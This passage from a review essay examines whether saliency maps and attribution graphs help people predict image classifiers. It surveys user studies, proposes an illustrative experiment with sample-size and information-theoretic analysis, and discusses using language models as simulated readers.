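This kind of intervention tests the arrows but not the names in the boxes. Suppressing the "Digital" features would have the same effect if they stood for technology or for any word that begins with "D". A researcher can test the name by changing the prompt. If the features stay active when "Dental" replaces "Digital" but not when "Electronic" does, they probably respond to the first letter more than to the meaning.

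According to *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, experts need hours to get a safety-relevant insight from one of these graphs. Their system uses AI agents to move through the graph and answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. On three test tasks, it did as well as or better than methods that don't use the graph. This suggests the graphs contain usable information, though a person looking at a diagram may not be able to extract it.

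It is unclear whether anyone has tested how accurately people read attribution graphs. The interventions compare the graph with the model, so they don't test whether two researchers would interpret the same graph the same way. Researchers could easily adapt the task used by Zimmermann and colleagues, showing readers a graph with two features marked and asking them to predict which one, if suppressed, would change the model's answer more.

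## Whether the pictures help readers predict the model

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph. Researchers call a test of this ability forward simulation. An unfaithful map, a misread colour or a misunderstood referent can each lead to a wrong prediction, so the test covers all the earlier steps. But people can also predict a good classifier's answers fairly well by naming the object themselves, so an experiment has to measure how much the map improves their predictions.

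### Readers compare a map with the one they would draw

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) offers a mathematical theory of how people use a saliency map to guess a network's answer. In this theory, people who haven't seen a map expect the network to answer as they would. When they see one, they compare it with the map they would draw to justify each possible answer, and shift their guess towards the answer whose map it resembles most.

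Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, and the network's answer is either "dog" (class A) or "sofa" (class B). Before seeing a map, a reader gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The theory updates these with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $e$ is the map and $P(c\mid x)$ is the reader's initial expectation. The likelihood $p(e\mid c,x)$ describes how well the map fits class $c$ in the reader's eyes:

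$$p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\big(-\lambda(1-s_c)\big)$$

The similarity $s_c$ is the cosine of the angle between the map and the reader's own map for class $c$, with each map treated as a list of pixel scores. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The only free parameter, $\lambda$, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike.

Now suppose the map mostly covers the sofa, so its similarity is 0.8 for B and 0.3 for A. If $\lambda$ is 5, a value chosen for illustration, the exponential is $e^{-1}=0.368$ for B and $e^{-3.5}=0.030$ for A. The factor $\lambda$ in front cancels, which gives

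$$P(B\mid e,x)=\frac{0.4\times0.368}{0.4\times0.368+0.6\times0.030}\approx0.89$$

The reader, who had leaned slightly towards "dog", is now fairly sure that the network answered "sofa". Dividing the probability of B by that of A shows what produced the change:

$$\frac{P(B\mid e,x)}{P(A\mid e,x)}=\frac{P(B\mid x)}{P(A\mid x)}\times\exp\big(\lambda(s_B-s_A)\big)$$

The map affects the reader's prediction only through the difference between the two similarities. If the reader would highlight the same region for both answers, the exponential is 1 and the map has no effect, however faithful it is. It also has no effect if the network relied on something the reader would not have highlighted for either answer, such as a shadow in the corner.

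Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, 59 of which the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photograph, people guessed whether the network had given the true label or one alternative, which was the network's actual answer whenever it was wrong. The researchers took the initial expectations from the guesses of 41 people who saw no maps, and another 46 people guessed with maps. To find out what maps readers would draw, the researchers asked 65 other participants to outline the important regions for the true labels and 72 to do so for the alternatives, then averaged the drawings.

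The theory predicted quite well which of the 89 photographs people would get right with a map (rank correlation 0.86). Part of this agreement probably comes from the initial expectations, since those were real people's answers for the same photographs. The researchers also had not planned this analysis. Their planned comparison is better evidence. The full formula predicted people's answers for photographs left out of the fitting with less error than the initial expectations alone (p = 0.006).

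The maps themselves had mixed effects. The researchers' regression gives these averages for how often people predicted the network's answer:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |
| Network right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |

Maps helped when people's own answer poorly predicted the network's. But when the network was wrong, people who saw maps still predicted its answer slightly less accurately than a coin toss would. The map made predictions worse for 33 of the 89 photographs. When the network was right, maps lowered people's accuracy by only three points, but most networks are right far more often than this one was here. If the gain on wrong answers and the loss on right ones stayed the same, maps would lower people's overall accuracy for any network that is right more than about 82% of the time.

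### Predicting new photographs

The participants in that experiment saw a map of the same photograph they had to judge. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that if such a map gave away the network's answer, participants could score perfectly without learning how the network works. They instead showed maps only on example photographs, as an earlier study had done, and then asked about new photographs without maps.

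In that earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels.

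People who saw maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the photographs, including four that did not contain it, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants did not know these proportions. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Across both groups, participants predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses.

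The maps had a much stronger effect on what people thought the network used. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to name features that mattered to the network. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not. For horses, people who saw maps mentioned the background and colour less often. This may have had drawbacks as well as benefits, because contrast and lighting can affect a network but have no location for a map to highlight. Maps were also of little use when the network missed an animal, since they usually highlighted almost nothing and people had to guess what evidence was missing.

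Colin and colleagues had better results in two of their three tasks. Each task had three rounds, in which participants studied five photographs with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The researchers compared six saliency methods with two controls: no map, and a map computed from the photograph without the network. About 30 people took part in each of the eight conditions for each task. The table shows how often participants predicted the network's answers correctly, averaged over the three rounds.

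| What people saw while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Input gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion map | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The network in the first task distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, grass or snow. The researchers chose photographs so that the network was wrong on half of them, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its answer. Grad-CAM, occlusion maps and SmoothGrad all improved predictions significantly. In the second task, non-experts had to work out how a network distinguished two plant families with similarly shaped leaves. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients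 gave significant gains of eight to ten points. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be better suited to a snowy background than to the veins of a leaf.

In the third task, the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped readers predict its answers. Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were less faithful or more complicated than the others, but neither explained the failure. They found that maps helped less when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked alike. If the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, the reader learns where to look but not whether the ears should be pointed or round. This agrees with the formula of Yang and colleagues, in which a map that fits both answers equally well can't change the reader's mind. But the three tasks differ in many ways, so the similarity of the highlighted regions is only a plausible explanation.

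People can also try to predict whether a network will be right. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave this task to graduates in information technology and analysed the answers of 166 people. For each of 12 classes, participants saw three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network recognises that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly. Each person saw maps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. LIME hides random pieces of a photograph and estimates how much each piece matters.

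| Method | Wrong predictions | Average error in estimating the network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 37% | 18 points |
| Guided Backpropagation | 39% | 20 points |
| LIME | 40% | 21 points |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both measures, and better than Guided Backpropagation only at estimating accuracy. Kares and colleagues note that only the Grad-CAM maps left the photograph clearly visible underneath, which may have made them easier to use. The experiment had no comparison group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. The small lead over Guided Backpropagation suggests that Grad-CAM did not convey much, because Guided Backpropagation's maps on ordinary photographs barely depend on what the network has learned. People trusted all three kinds of map about equally.

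### Judging whether the model is right

A map might still help people notice when an answer they have been shown is wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this with 320 lay participants in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021). Participants saw photographs with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was correct. This task is easier to do without understanding the network, because anyone who recognises the object can ignore the explanation.

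One group saw only the confidence score. Three groups also saw a map. The first group's map came from Grad-CAM, the second's from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score, and the third's from a program that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training photographs of the class the network had named. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the network's label was right, on varied ImageNet photographs and on photographs of dog breeds.

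| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels in the researchers' collection were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs very slightly to fool the network. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group scored on dog breeds.

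On ImageNet, Grad-CAM helped people almost no more than the confidence score alone. Similar examples helped more, probably because they often exposed the error. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, people could compare the bird with three real lorikeets and see that the plumage was different. But dog breeds can look so alike that the examples seemed to confirm wrong labels. People who saw examples or extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse on dogs than those who saw only the confidence score.

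The results for heatmaps look better without the altered photographs and with the rest weighted by how common each kind is in ImageNet. On this measure, a simple rule that accepts labels above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw the confidence score were right 84.8%. People who also saw a heatmap beat the rule by about six to eight points, but they did so with all three kinds of heatmap, including the one that does not use the classifier. Much of the benefit may come from directing people's eyes to the main object, which requires no information about the network.

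Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar examples averaged 76.7%. These groups were very small, but the results gave no sign that expertise makes Grad-CAM more useful.

### Placebo explanations

Like a placebo in a drug trial, a map that ignores the classifier shows how well people do when given something that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used this control with bar charts instead of maps. They showed 796 people explanations of two models that predict Airbnb listing prices and asked which model would be more accurate. Each person made ten such comparisons. For some participants, the bars showed random numbers.

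People who saw random bars chose the better model 54.8% of the time. Those who saw the actual weights of two kinds of simple linear model did no better, at 50.9% and 54.2%, while those who saw SHAP values for a more complex model chose correctly 61.6% of the time. In the half of the experiment that used more features of each listing, people who saw random bars were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions told them not to. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten comparisons. In the same half of the experiment, people who saw SHAP values were right 69.5% of the time, which is almost 20 points better than guessing but only nine points better than with random bars.

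People in this task chose between models, so the figures are weak evidence on whether saliency maps help people predict one. But experiments on prediction also need a placebo. In the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who saw the placebo map, which doesn't depend on the network, did no better than people who saw no map. This makes their Grad-CAM result more convincing, because the gain can't have come just from having a colourful picture to study.

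### Maps with a known share of errors

Saliency methods differ in sharpness and clutter as well as in faithfulness, so comparing them can't show how much faithfulness matters to readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making artificial maps that differed only in correctness.

They used curves instead of photographs, so that participants could not rely on recognising an object. The experiment worked as follows:

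1. Each curve has 200 points and wanders up and down at random. The researchers added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that is 30 points long, at a random place. The random movements produce peaks and valleys of similar size, so it is hard to tell which one matters without help.
2. A heatmap over the curve highlights a section of the same length. In the fully correct version, this is the section with the added peak or valley. In the others, the researchers moved the highlight to the left or right, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right section. They also added some noise to make the heatmaps look realistic.
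3. Each of the 200 participants saw maps of only one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

The supposed AI was a fixed rule rather than a real network. It always output A for an added peak and B for an added valley, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation was. Even with a correct heatmap, participants still had to look at the curve under the highlight and work out that its shape mattered.

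| Correctness of the maps | Correct predictions, last 20 curves | People who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. It differed little between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a further drop of ten points or more. Baer and colleagues think this suggests that maps stop being useful below some threshold between 70% and 100%. They can't say where in that range it lies, because the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

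The threshold may not be real, because a steady decline that stops when people are guessing would produce much the same figures. People who guess are right half the time, so once correctness had fallen to 70%, accuracy could drop only about four more points. Before that, accuracy fell by similar amounts, an estimated 6.6 points as correctness went from 100% to 85% and 8.1 points as it went from 85% to 70%.

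A map can be mostly right and still be almost useless. At 70% correctness, the highlight covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered. The edges of the highlight may have misled people. A highlight shifted to one side of a peak includes one flank and some of the curve beyond it, so it may look like a slope. Because the researchers shifted some highlights left and others right, the direction of the slope doesn't indicate the class.

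Correctness clearly made a difference in this experiment, where Baer and colleagues varied it over a wide range and kept everything else the same. The result seems to contradict Colin and colleagues, who found that more faithful saliency methods were not more useful to people. But the methods in that study also looked different from each other, and the differences in faithfulness may have been too small to matter.

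Even with fully correct maps, many people struggled to predict the model. Of the 51 participants who saw these maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the last 20 curves, but many of the rest were close to guessing, so the average of 69% describes few of them well. The researchers can't explain why so many failed, but six people in this group mentioned only the heatmap, and not the curve, when they described in writing how the AI decided. They may never have worked out that the highlight marked where to look. Readers had a similar problem with the foxes, where they knew the location but not the property. Here participants had only two shapes to tell apart and 20 rounds of feedback, and the task was still too hard for about half of them.

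People also had a poor sense of how well they understood the AI. Among those whose maps were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how it worked, although the group did hardly better than chance. Among those with fully correct maps, 59% agreed.

### Correct predictions from a wrong rule

After the last curve, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 people who got at least 16 of 20 predictions right with fully correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend or how much the curve varied, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the scores of these 11 people, because someone who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. In a group of 51, fewer than one person would be expected to score that high by guessing.

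Some of them may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words. People can recognise a face easily but describe it badly, and a bump in an abstract curve is not much easier to describe. Short written answers are also difficult to classify, and the two researchers who coded them independently initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

A wrong rule can also lead to correct predictions if it usually agrees with the right one. Suppose that a network answers "wolf" whenever a photograph contains snow, and a reader believes that it responds to bare trees. Snow and bare trees often appear together, so 100 photographs might look like this:

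| Photographs | Contents | Network's answer | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Snow and bare trees | "Wolf" | "Wolf" |
| 45 | Neither | "Husky" | "Husky" |
| 5 | Snow only | "Wolf" | "Husky" |
| 5 | Bare trees only | "Husky" | "Wolf" |

The reader predicts 90 of the network's 100 answers correctly but is wrong about their cause. The ten wrong predictions are for the photographs that contain only one of the two cues. A heatmap over a snowy forest would not correct the mistake, because it would cover both the snow and the trees. The mistake hardly matters to a reader who only wants to predict the network's answers on similar photographs, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to fix the network, because removing the trees from the training photographs would not help.

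People who knew the right rule did not always predict well either. With maps that were 85% correct, 17 people named peaks or valleys, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves correctly. They may have looked for the right thing in slightly the wrong place. The maps in the cat and horse experiment also affected people's ideas about the network far more than their predictions. A study that tests only people's understanding of the model, or only their predictions, can therefore give the wrong impression of the other.

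### When a map helps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of these, 47 compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. Among those 47, 26 found some benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found some harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

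Whether the maps helped people depended heavily on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to find out whether a network relied on something it should not, such as a background or an artefact in the data. They also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart when used as feedback during training. They usually did not help people classify images, whether those people were doctors reading medical scans or lay people sorting everyday objects.

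Müller also found that maps tended to help people understand the network when its answer was wrong, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. When people were classifying the image themselves, maps helped only if the network's answer was correct. The map then directs them to useful evidence, whereas a map for a wrong answer can lead them to accept that answer. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the network more often without making them more accurate.

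Of the 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, 19 found the ordinary maps did worse. That count may overstate the advantage of the alternatives, because about half of the publications in the review used their user study to evaluate a new technique, and researchers generally hope their own technique will do better.

These results suggest that a map is most likely to improve readers' predictions when the network relies on something in an unexpected place that readers can easily recognise once they look there. For example, readers would not have guessed that the snow behind a husky mattered. The map separates the snow from the animal, and after seeing a few examples with the network's answers, readers can apply the rule to new photographs. If the map highlights the animal, it only confirms what most readers already assumed.

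## How to test whether a picture communicates

If an experiment records only readers' predictions, researchers can't tell whether a wrong prediction comes from the map, its colours, what it refers to or the reader's reasoning. A good test therefore uses a separate task to check each step between the model and the reader's prediction.

| Link | Task | Right answer | Chance level | Failure it detects |
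|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score to cause | Find the region with the highest scores | The planted cause | How often a random map would pick the same region | The scores don't track the model |
| Picture to score | Say which of two ringed spots on the map has the higher score | The plotted numbers | 50% | Readers misread the colours |
| Picture to referent | Choose what the map is about from a list that includes "none of these" | The feature or class behind the map | One in three, with three equally frequent answers | Readers see where but not what |
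| Picture to prediction | Predict the model's output for new inputs | The model's actual output | The score of people who saw no picture | Readers can't use what they saw |

A computer can test whether the scores identify the cause of a model's output without any readers, but the researcher has to know that cause. A researcher who plants a cue in the training data should also change the cue and check that the output changes accordingly, because, as Baer and colleagues point out, a network can be highly accurate on such data without using the intended cue.

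The question about ringed spots concerns only the picture. Readers can answer it perfectly without learning anything about the network, even if the map is made of random numbers.

### An illustrative experiment

This hypothetical experiment combines a planted cause and a hidden referent, which earlier studies used separately. It compares the same map with and without a stated target.

1. **Networks.** Every picture is a grey tile with a disc, a bar and a cross in random places, each either dark or pale. Three networks answer "yes" or "no" to each tile, and each goes by the shade of a different mark, with dark meaning "yes". The researcher changes one mark at a time in 1,000 tiles to confirm that each network responds only to its own mark.
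2. **Examples.** In each puzzle, a reader sees four tiles with one network's answers. The three marks on a tile are either all dark or all pale, so the answers fit every mark equally well. Only a map can reveal which one decides.
3. **Conditions.** The researcher assigns 400 people at random to four groups of 100. One group sees no map. Another sees random maps, which highlight the same randomly chosen mark throughout a puzzle. The other two see correct maps, either alone or with the caption "Red shows what counted most towards the network's answer."
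4. **Questions.** People with maps compare two ringed spots. Everyone then answers "What decides the network's answer?" by choosing the disc, the bar or "none of these", which is right when the cross decides. They state how likely they are to be right, from 33% to 100%, and predict the network's answers for four new tiles without maps.

Each person solves 12 puzzles, four per network, from a pool of 60. Nobody learns the right answers until the end.

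The researcher draws the correct maps from the known cause, so any errors in those two groups come from how people read the maps. Another group could see Grad-CAM maps of the same networks, which would show how many more errors people make when the maps come from a real method.

A "none of these" option matters because a map can highlight an object even when the map is meant to show something else, as Bilgiç and colleagues found with prompts for absent objects. Without that option, readers can't reject both of the listed objects. It has to be the right answer as often as each of the others, or people will learn to avoid it.

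In two of the four new tiles, the deciding mark has a different shade from both other marks. In the remaining two, it matches one of the others, a different one each time. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the tiles. Someone who follows the deciding mark gets all four tiles right, while someone who follows either of the other marks gets only one right. People who choose a mark at random, go with the majority of the marks or always answer "yes" average two correct answers. If the tiles covered all six mixtures of dark and pale equally, people could score 67% without any map by going with the majority.

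The pattern of scores shows which link failed. If readers of the correct map score 95% on the ringed spots but only 40% on the referent, they can read the colours but don't understand what a highlighted mark means. If the caption raises 40% to 80%, the missing explanation was the problem. People who name the right mark 80% of the time and follow the mark they named should predict

$$0.8\times100\% + 0.2\times25\% = 85\%$$

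of the answers correctly. A much lower figure would mean that they can't apply what they know. A higher one would mean that they know more than they can put into words.

### Sample size and analysis

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

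people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual accuracy. Baer and colleagues planned for a $\sigma$ of 0.173, but it turned out to be 0.237 in the group with fully correct maps, which probably contributed to their inconclusive comparison between 100% and 85% correctness. With $\sigma = 0.24$ and a difference of 10 points, the formula gives 91 people per group, so 100 leaves a small margin. A difference of five points would require about 360 per group.

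Each group gives 1,200 answers about the referent, but they don't count as 1,200 independent observations, because a person who understands one map will probably understand the next. If a fifth of the variation in correctness lies between people, the 12 answers per person reduce the effective number to

$$\frac{1200}{1+(12-1)\times0.2}=375$$

The margin of error around an accuracy of 60% is then about five percentage points. It would be under three if the answers were independent.

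Pictures differ too. If everyone solved the same 12 puzzles, one unusually easy tile could distort the result, and nobody could tell whether the finding would hold for other tiles. With a pool of 60, each puzzle gets about 20 answers per group. The analysis can then estimate the effect of the condition, the person and the puzzle together:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_{\text{condition}}+u_i+v_j$$

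Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ solves puzzle $j$, $u_i$ is the person's general ability, and $v_j$ is how easy the puzzle is. The model can also let the benefit of a map vary between puzzles.

Items can differ greatly in difficulty. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a model of this type to analyse 720 predictions about 60 cases. The difficulty of the cases had a standard deviation of 2.29 on the model's scale. If an average case has a 50% success rate, a case one standard deviation easier has a 91% rate and a case one standard deviation harder has a 9% rate. None of the explanations in that experiment had an effect nearly as large.

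The researcher should compare people's confidence ratings with their accuracy. If people are right 60% of the time and say they are 80% sure on average, they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. The researcher should also compare confidence in right and wrong answers. A map that raises confidence equally in both doesn't help people notice their own mistakes. The random-map group shows how much confidence an uninformative map produces.

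### How much readers learn, in bits

Accuracy depends on the number of options and doesn't show how people went wrong. A table of right answers against given answers contains more detail. These invented results are for one group of 100 people:

| What decides | Answered "disc" | Answered "bar" | Answered "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Bar | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Cross | 80 | 80 | 240 |

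One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. A choice between three takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The information that the answers $A$ contain about the referents $R$ is

$$I(R;A)=\sum_{r,a}p(r,a)\log_2\frac{p(r,a)}{p(r)\,p(a)}$$

With 60% accuracy and evenly spread errors, this becomes

$$I = 1.585+0.6\log_2 0.6+2\times0.2\log_2 0.2\approx0.21$$

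Readers have therefore gained about 0.21 bits out of a possible 1.58, or 14%, although 60% sounds like a moderate success.

The measure ignores whether the answers are correct. If everyone chose "bar" for the disc, "none of these" for the bar and "disc" for the cross, accuracy would be zero but the information would be the full 1.58 bits, because you could still tell the network from the answer. Researchers should report both accuracy and information. Low accuracy with high information suggests a consistent misunderstanding, such as reading a colour scale backwards, and a legend might fix it. If both are low, either the picture didn't contain the answer or readers couldn't find it there.

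Measuring information in bits also lets us compare how much the method loses with how much readers lose. Reda and colleagues mention earlier work that treats a visualization as a communication channel and measures how much information it loses. Suppose that a real saliency method highlights the right mark in 80% of puzzles and spreads its errors evenly. Its maps then contain roughly 0.66 bits of information about the cause, and by the data-processing inequality, readers with no other information can't gain more than that. If they gain 0.21 bits, the method lost 0.92 bits and the readers lost another 0.45.

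The formula gives too high a result when there are few answers. With three options and $N$ answers, it adds roughly $2.9/N$ bits by chance. For one person's 12 answers this is 0.24 bits, more than the effect in the example, so the researcher should pool answers from a group. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of both people and puzzles gives a margin of error.

### Why ratings and human outlines are no substitute

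Asking people whether a map was clear, satisfying or trustworthy is much easier than testing their performance, but Baer and colleagues found that such ratings correlated only weakly with accuracy. Participants rated five statements about qualities such as completeness, helpfulness and their own understanding. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their highest correlation with accuracy was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

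With fully correct maps, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. But among the people in that group who predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.10, so ratings were least informative about the people whose understanding was in doubt.

Confidence can rise while accuracy barely changes. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, two language models predicted which of four ranges, from small to very large, another model's output fell into. When they received SHAP values, metrics and a written explanation, their mean confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92, but their accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 39.2%. Always answering "medium" would have been right 48% of the time.

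The order of the questions can also affect ratings. Bilgiç and colleagues revealed the right class before asking people how much they trusted a heatmap, so the ratings may partly reflect whether people had just been right. Ratings do help show whether people would want to use a display, which is worth knowing once the display works.

Another common shortcut is to compare a map with a region that people have outlined. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, train vision-language models to answer questions about images, and calculate

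$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\text{sum of scores inside the box}}{\text{sum of scores in the whole image}}$$

The box marks the area that people consider relevant to the question. Gong and colleagues treat alignment as a measure of faithful reasoning and reward the model for it during training. But as with the masks on X-rays, a faithful map scores badly if the model relies on something outside the box, and a program that finds the main object without using the model may score close to 1. Alignment measures agreement with people, so it can't show whether training changed what the model relies on or only changed where the map is bright.

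Gong and colleagues also tested whether the pixels their maps ranked highest affect the model's output, by deleting them. They measured how probable the original output remained, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the intact one. On one set of captioned photographs, deleting the top 15% of pixels lowered the score to 59, compared with 82 for Grad-CAM's top 15%.

The outlines may be wrong. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, asked 33 people to mark a named subject in each of several paintings, then rank seven saliency maps by how well they matched. People agreed strongly about the maps for a snake or flowers, but not about those for "lustful". In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other women as the Virgin Mary. A map that highlighted only the right woman would have scored lower because it didn't match their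 outlines.

### Language models as readers

Language models can act as readers in thousands of trials at little cost. *Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (2025) describes proposals to substitute them for people, but warns that they can outperform human participants. If a model reads pictures better than people do, its results could make a confusing picture seem clear.

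They may also do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how a text classifier would label film reviews, short biographies and other texts. The classifier was right on half of the test texts, so giving the true label every time would have scored 50%. Yet a language model that was given only the task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed its predictions only slightly.

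Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" created another problem. An explanation that only linked each label to its real name beat every other concept-based method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works. Human readers could use the same shortcut, so a study that hides what the labels refer to should include a control that reveals only the real names.

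Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the classifier's mistakes as test cases, along with tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. They tested language models with up to 15 billion weights, without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may make better use of explanations, but they may also need them less.

For a simulated reader to stand in for people, it has to fail on the same pictures as they do. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested this with 45 vision models and published data from human observers. In one task, the models identified objects from their silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi measured whether a model and the observers were right and wrong on the same images:

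$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen by chance, given their accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time and people 75%, they would agree on 70% of images by chance. Actual agreement of 80% would give a $\kappa$ of 0.33.

Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the observers, but only four of these matched the observers' errors as closely as the observers matched one another's. A model that resembled people on one task often did not on another, so Athreya and Malladi advise testing a model on the specific task before using it in place of people.

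*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) reports that describing a person in the prompt rarely makes a vision-language model answer like that person. It cites a study by Natalie and colleagues, who built personas for 40 people with low vision. Adding information about a person's vision to a minimal prompt left GPT-4o's agreement with that person at 0.59. Adding one of the person's own answers raised it to 0.70.

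A language model is still useful for finding flaws in an experiment before people take part. If it can identify the deciding mark without a map, the examples give too much away. It can also compare many displays quickly, as in the work by Gu and colleagues, but the best display still needs to be tested with people.

### A model of human vision as the reader

In August 2026, Reda and colleagues proposed that computer models of human vision should replace studies of visual encodings, and they tested the idea on scatterplots. Their model of early vision applies filters for edges in four orientations at several scales and summarises the responses in about 1,000 statistics. A simple classifier then learns to tell from these statistics which of two scatterplots shows the stronger correlation. The researchers measured how different two correlations had to be for the classifier to choose correctly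 75% of the time. Its thresholds were close to those of people at all six starting correlations, although it was trained without any human judgements.

Researchers could use a model like this to check the link from picture to score across thousands of maps and colour scales, while an experiment with people can cover only a few. The illustrative experiment, for instance, used discs and bars, so its results might not carry over to tumours in a scan.

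But the classifier learned from the true correlations, so its success shows only that the information is available to early vision, and people may not use it. Reda and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to extend the approach to other charts and tasks, show that it favours designs that work for people, and reproduce human errors. The approach also leaves out memory, attention and reasoning, and they accept it "cannot replace user studies entirely". Naming a referent or predicting what a network will do depends heavily on reasoning, so those links still have to be tested with human readers.

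### Expert readers and published figures

Results from crowdworkers may not apply to radiologists or interpretability researchers. Experts may notice that a highlighted region makes no medical sense, but they may also predict well without a map, so the experiment needs a group of experts who see no map. A study can also end up with very few experts. Schneider's results did not differ significantly with knowledge of art history, but only about five participants described themselves as advanced or expert.

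When experts are scarce, each one can solve puzzles both with and without maps, in random order and on different networks. If each expert solves 12 puzzles per condition and gets about 60% right, the difference between their two scores will have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points from chance alone. Detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 32 experts, or 16 if each solves twice as many puzzles. The test needs somewhat more experts if maps help some of them more than others.

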